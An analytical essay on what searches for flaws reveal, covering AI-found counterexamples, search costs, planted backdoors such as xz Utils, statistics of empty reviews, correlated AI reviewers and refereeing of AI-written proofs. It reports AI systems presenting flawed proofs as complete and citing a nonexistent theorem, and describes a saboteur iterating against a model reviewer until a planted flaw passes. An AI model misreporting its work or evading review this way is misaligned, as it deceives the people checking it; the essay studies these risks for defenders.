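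Gowers is less sure about methods that require a sense of whether one is making progress. A mathematician may leave most of an object unspecified, work out which conditions it must satisfy, and fill in the details as they become clear, much as van den Essen did with his polynomials. She may also try to prove that no counterexample exists and study where the proof fails, or start with a wrong guess and repair it. Each choice leads to many others, so she can succeed only if she abandons bad ones early. Gowers calls this ability a "nose". He had found that GPT-5.6 Pro's output often described a problem as reduced to a narrower question. This seemed promising at first, but not after five such claims with no visible progress.

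He suggests that models may be slow to learn this because published proofs leave out the dead ends, and because a system that can run a huge search has little reason to prune it. But he expects models to improve quickly, and he describes his post as a record of how things stood in early August 2026. His evidence is a few famous successes, experts' reactions and his own conversations with one model.

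The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* adds that people find flaws in ciphers the same way, by trying a great many things. SIKE only partly fits this. No amount of trying keys would have broken it, but a searcher that knew both Kani's theorem and the design of SIKE might have, by trying the two together among thousands of other combinations. The strength of models that matters here is their breadth of knowledge, which the mathematicians who worked on unit distances lacked.

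In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conjectures instead of famous ones. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers in a dataset called OpenConjecture, picked 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol first tried to prove or refute each conjecture. Those it could not settle went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro along with the failed attempt, and those still unsettled went to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

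| Attempt | Model | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the 200 conjectures and proofs of 55. No expert checked any of them. A new copy of the same model reviewed each proposal and accepted 84% overall, but the reviewer may miss the same errors as the copy that wrote the proposal. Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to treat the figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

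A reviewing model also judged how original the accepted counterexamples were. About 60% of those from the first two attempts were off-the-shelf examples that a specialist would know to try, and the rest were standard constructions, which agrees with Gowers's account. Five of the six from the third attempt involved a non-obvious choice. That attempt may have got further because of the stronger model or the earlier failed attempts.

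Many of the easily found counterexamples exploited loose wording. A model refuted one conjecture about groups with the trivial group, which has one element, and another about graphs with a one-point graph. The model's answers often described the example as refuting the conjecture "exactly as stated" and included a suggested condition that would exclude it. Whoever wrote the conjecture had probably taken that condition for granted. Such a counterexample reveals a real flaw in the statement but usually leaves the idea behind it untouched. Once the author adds the missing condition, the search for a flaw in the idea has to start again.

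Jenne and colleagues point out that many conjectures in papers are not problems that experts have tried and failed to solve, and that some have never been attempted. So the number of easy refutations doesn't show that open problems in general have become easy. A first search on an unattempted question costs about a dollar, and authors who run one before publishing could at least fix their wording.

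Prices for harder problems are difficult to compare because companies seldom report failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI said each of ten mathematical results cost under $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. He also reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods, and told the model in its prompts that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The median price of a first attempt in OpenConjecture was about $1.

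According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind reported that its system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If this means $300 for every problem it tried, the whole run cost about $106,000, or almost $12,000 for each success. Searches of this kind are still cheap compared with the years that mathematicians put in. But counting only the money spent on successes underestimates the cost of finding a flaw, and here it could do so by a factor of about 40.

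### Flaws that someone has hidden

The collision between Kempe's swaps and the key leak from SIKE's extra points were both accidental. Accidental flaws tend to occur where people find the work difficult, and reviewers know roughly where that is. Someone who plants a flaw can use that knowledge to put it elsewhere.

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and a reviewer has time to examine 1,000. If 60% of accidental flaws occur in the 1,000 most complicated places, she has a 60% chance of catching an accidental flaw by examining those. A saboteur who knows her habits hides his flaw in one of the other 9,000 places, and she never finds it. Her best protection against him is to choose places at random, which gives her a 10% chance of catching his flaw wherever he puts it. But this also lowers her chance of catching an accidental flaw from 60% to 10%.

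A saboteur can also choose when the flaw shows. An accidental bug in a login page might let in anyone who types a quotation mark in the name field, and a tester who feeds the page random text will soon find it. A planted flaw can appear only when someone enters one particular 20-character string that only the saboteur knows. There are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ such strings, and at a billion tries a second a tester would need about 10²³ years to try them all. Adding the flaw takes the saboteur a few minutes. The tester would do better to read the code, so the saboteur has to make the relevant lines look harmless or ensure that nobody reads them.

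Both precautions appeared in an attack on xz Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 this person released two versions containing a backdoor into the computers that ran them. The harmful code was in files that looked like damaged test data, and the script that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public source code. The backdoor worked only for someone with a particular secret key.

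Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 while investigating something else. He had noticed that remote logins on his machine took about half a second longer than they should, a side effect that the backdoor's author had failed to hide. Reviewers looking for familiar kinds of bug would probably not have found the backdoor, because the code contained no careless mistake.

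Attackers have an advantage even when they only look for accidental flaws. Suppose a program has 20 such flaws, and the defender has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. She finds all 20 only about 12% of the time, and the attacker needs just one that she missed. But the defender can start before anyone uses the program, and she can rewrite or remove parts that are too complicated to check.

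Cheap searches by language models help the defender find accidental flaws, because she can afford to check all 10,000 places instead of 1,000. They may help less against a saboteur who can use the same model. He can plant a flaw, run the model on the result, and try another hiding place whenever the model finds it. Even if it catches 99% of his attempts, he needs about 100 tries on average. At a dollar per review, that costs him $100, and he submits only the version that passed. If the defender keeps her reviewing methods secret, he has to test his attempts on her and risk being caught each time.

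## What a search that finds no flaw shows

A defender whose tests and reviews have found no flaws still has to decide whether to release the program. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The exception is a test that covers every case, such as checking every row, column and box of a sudoku.

The commenter who raised this problem with Christiano objected that fixing one reported problem after another gives people no reason to believe that the code does what it should. Repairs can also undo each other. For example, making a medical test always positive stops it from missing sick people, and making it always negative stops it from alarming healthy people, but preventing both errors is much harder. Wei Dai raised the same difficulty about arguments in general, asking how people would know that it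 was safe to stop looking for hidden flaws and press the run button.

### What each empty search is worth

A search that finds no flaw can't make anyone certain that none exists, but we can calculate how much it should lower the estimated risk. The odds of a flaw are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't. After the search, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the chance that the search would have missed an existing flaw.

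Suppose a reviewer thinks a program is as likely to have a serious flaw as not. Five people then search it, and each would find an existing flaw 30% of the time. If their searches are independent, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If none of them finds a flaw, the odds that one exists fall from 1 to 0.17, and the probability falls from 50% to 0.17/1.17, or about 14%.

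This assumes that a search can reveal any flaw. Suppose instead that a fifth of flaws are ones these searchers can never find, such as a road missing from the delivery company's list. Five searches then miss an existing flaw with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.33, and the chance of a flaw falls only to about 25%. More searches of the same kind can't bring it below 0.2/1.2, about 17%.

| Empty searches | Chance of a flaw if searchers can see every kind | Chance of a flaw if a fifth are invisible to them |
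|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 43% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 13 | 1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 17% |

The searchers can't tell which column they are in, because in both cases all they see is one empty search after another.

How common serious flaws are among comparable programs matters as much as the searching. If only 2% have one, five empty searches lower the risk to about 0.3%, or 0.7% if the searches cannot find some kinds of flaw. For an unusual candidate, nobody may know how common flaws are or how likely a search is to find one. The Jacobian conjecture survived for 87 years, but nobody could have said how likely mathematicians' work on it was to find a counterexample.

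### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a program, another finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, so her 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the two found 25, so about five remain.

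The method relies on the two searches being independent. If the program has ten more flaws that neither reviewer can see, the estimate is still 30, and 15 flaws remain instead of five. The estimate is worse when the reviewers think alike. If both find the same 20 flaws out of 40, they would conclude that none remain.

Other estimates come from fuzzing, in which testers run a program on huge numbers of random inputs. They can then apply a formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next input reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. If ten million inputs produced 40 kinds of failure and six of these occurred only once, the chance is about six in ten million.

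When nothing has failed, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. The tester can instead say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three divided by the number of inputs. After ten million inputs without a failure, this limit is three in ten million, so a service that handles a billion similar inputs a day could still fail 300 times daily. The limit applies only to inputs like those the tester tried, so it doesn't cover the different inputs an attacker will try.

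Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the computing power needed to find bugs grows, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. But to find one more bug in the same time, testers might need to double the number of machines. At that rate, finding ten more bugs would take about 1,000 times as many machines. This is probably because random inputs trigger common bugs early, and a much smaller share of inputs triggers each remaining bug.

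When new bugs stop appearing, a tester can conclude that another search on the same budget will probably find nothing, but not that no bugs remain. Someone with 1,000 times the machines might find ten more.

### Why a second copy of the same model adds less

People often get more searches by asking the same language model again. The calculation for five searchers would then be too optimistic, because a flaw that one run misses is more likely to be missed by the next.

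In the extreme case, a model always finds one half of all flaws and never finds the other half. If the chance of a flaw starts at 50%, an empty search by this model lowers it to 33%, and an empty search by a second copy doesn't lower it further. An empty search by a different searcher, who also finds half of all flaws but independently of the model, would lower it to 20%. Real models fall between these two cases. Their answers vary from run to run, so asking again helps with flaws they notice only sometimes. Developers use this variation. For example, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests how checking improves when a model examines each of 16 AI-written proofs several times. Mathematicians had found flaws in 13 of them.

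Earlier searches also change which flaws are left. In the example where a fifth of flaws are invisible, the first search finds 24% of all flaws. After five rounds of searching and repairing, about 60% of the remaining flaws are invisible, and the next search finds only 12% of what is left. A model that has already checked its own draft has done some of these rounds, so a reviewer's recall on ordinary work overstates the share of remaining flaws that another copy of the model would catch.

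This may be why new copies of GPT-6 Astra Pro accepted all 17 answers the same model had proposed to Jenne and colleagues, though the answers may simply be right.

A second search is most useful when the searcher knows things the first searcher didn't, as the people who broke SIKE did. Models from different companies probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, but they learn from much of the same text.

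### Reviewers who rarely find anything

A searcher can also be more likely to miss a flaw when they rarely find one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

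If reviewers of AI systems' work behaved in the same way, they would become less reliable as the systems improved. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are flawed, a reviewer who misses 7% of the flawed ones accepts seven of them, and one who misses 30% accepts 30. With the second reviewer, the risk that an accepted candidate is flawed is still low, at about 0.3%, but it was only 1% before the review.

The experiments took place in a laboratory and used pictures, so the percentages may not apply to someone who spends days on a proof. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty responses. In later experiments with more complicated images, corrections didn't always help.

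Weapons are rare in airport luggage, so airports add pictures of fictitious ones to the X-ray images. Screeners then find something more often, and their employers can measure how much they miss. Organizations that review mostly sound programs or proofs could plant flaws in the same way. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how often they catch the planted kinds of flaws, but not how often they catch kinds that nobody thought to plant.

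### AI-written proofs and their referees

Mathematicians learned in 2026 how often a proof that looks right is wrong. In *First Proof* (2026), a group of them posed ten questions from their own unpublished research and put the encrypted answers online. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system before the group released the key.

OpenAI shared its model's ten answers on 14 February. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first believed that its answer to problem 2 was likely correct. By 20 February, after the organisers' commentary and analysis by others, it considered the answer incorrect. It gave five others a high chance of being right, and experts were still reviewing several more. Scientific American described most of the submitted answers as "very convincing nonsense", and experts began to question some credible-looking ones almost as soon as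 the organisers released the key. Experts didn't always agree. For *RMA* (2026), a paper on another AI system for mathematics, at least three experts judged the answers to each problem, and a verdict was listed as inconclusive unless all of them agreed.

For the next ten problems the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the verdicts on 39 answers, each reviewed by two or three referees. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

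| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Cost of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (nine answers) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro told it to keep working until it had a complete proof, and half its answers failed. The 50% starting chance in the earlier example is therefore realistic for a research-level proof by a strong public model in mid-2026. (Several systems did admit that some of their answers were only partial.)

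Referees repeatedly found that the answers explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. One answer relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed result was essentially the statement the system had to prove.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was asked whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Its answer, that there is at most one, was correct. But the proof it presented as complete cited a result as if it held for every starting point, when the result allows exceptions that together have probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. All three referees rejected the proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

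Sometimes the referees couldn't settle whether a gap was a flaw. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 treated a key step as a known fact, but of the two citations for that step, one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the step was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

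The verdict in such a case depends on who has to supply the missing argument. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that differ on this. The stricter one, for olympiad problems, treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error even if the strategy is clear. The other, for First Proof answers, treats the gap as minor if the answer states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has no verified reason why the route fails. Under the second policy, a grader who searches for such a reason and finds none must therefore treat the gap as minor if the answer meets the other conditions.

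### The cost of referees

If all 30 referees worked both days of their meeting, grading each answer took about a day and a half of an expert's time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its answers in about 40 minutes each, for about $12. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The magazine reports that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

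The organisers tried to make systems bear part of this burden in the third round, whose results they released on 14 October 2026. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and declining a problem scored zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system would gain by submitting only answers that are more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that "right" here includes answers with small, easily fixed errors.

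Developers also use models to decide which answers deserve an expert's attention. According to *Nature*, language models still miss many errors in proofs and report some that don't exist. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that worked on 420 open problems from papers at STOC 2026, a conference on the theory of computing. The system flagged 41 answers as promising, and people who assessed them counted four as solutions. Some of the other 37 may have been correct proofs for problems that the system copied inaccurately from the papers.

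A stricter filter did much better in *QED* (2026). The system's verifier examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts later accepted all 17. But the experts' review was also a search that found no flaw. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance that 17 in a row were correct. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

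Companies can announce results much faster than experts can referee them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 2 August that none of ten new mathematical results from OpenAI had gone through peer review. On 15 September the mathematician Henry Cohn wrote about the backlog of unchecked results, and in October OpenAI released more manuscripts for mathematicians to check.

A literature search that finds nothing can also mislead people. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The website that lists these problems had marked them as open because Thomas Bloom, who runs it, had found no solution. Bloom called Weil's claim a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published, and Weil deleted his post.

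### A machine check of a different proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on a proof that this can happen. Another model then took 17 hours to write a proof in Lean.

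Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it was difficult to extract any human understanding from it. OpenAI has since set up an outside advisory group to help review and publish new results.

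If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof is a strong reason to accept the theorem. It is less clear whether the theorem answers the question the prize depends on. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify only through a controversial loophole.

The Lean proof is a much weaker reason to trust the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in that range. When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, so Lean accepted the result without checking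 the faulty step.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the function it is computed from. The closest results in the Lean code need m + 5 derivatives, so they prove less than the manuscript claims. A later bound on the effect of pressure differs from its Lean version in both the formula and the argument. The researchers don't claim that either step in the manuscript is wrong. When they told ChatGPT they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, it described the difference in less than four minutes.

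OpenAI's theorem doesn't depend on these steps of the manuscript, because the Lean proof uses its own versions of them. But mathematicians often reuse lemmas, and anyone who needs Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives has to check the written argument themselves.
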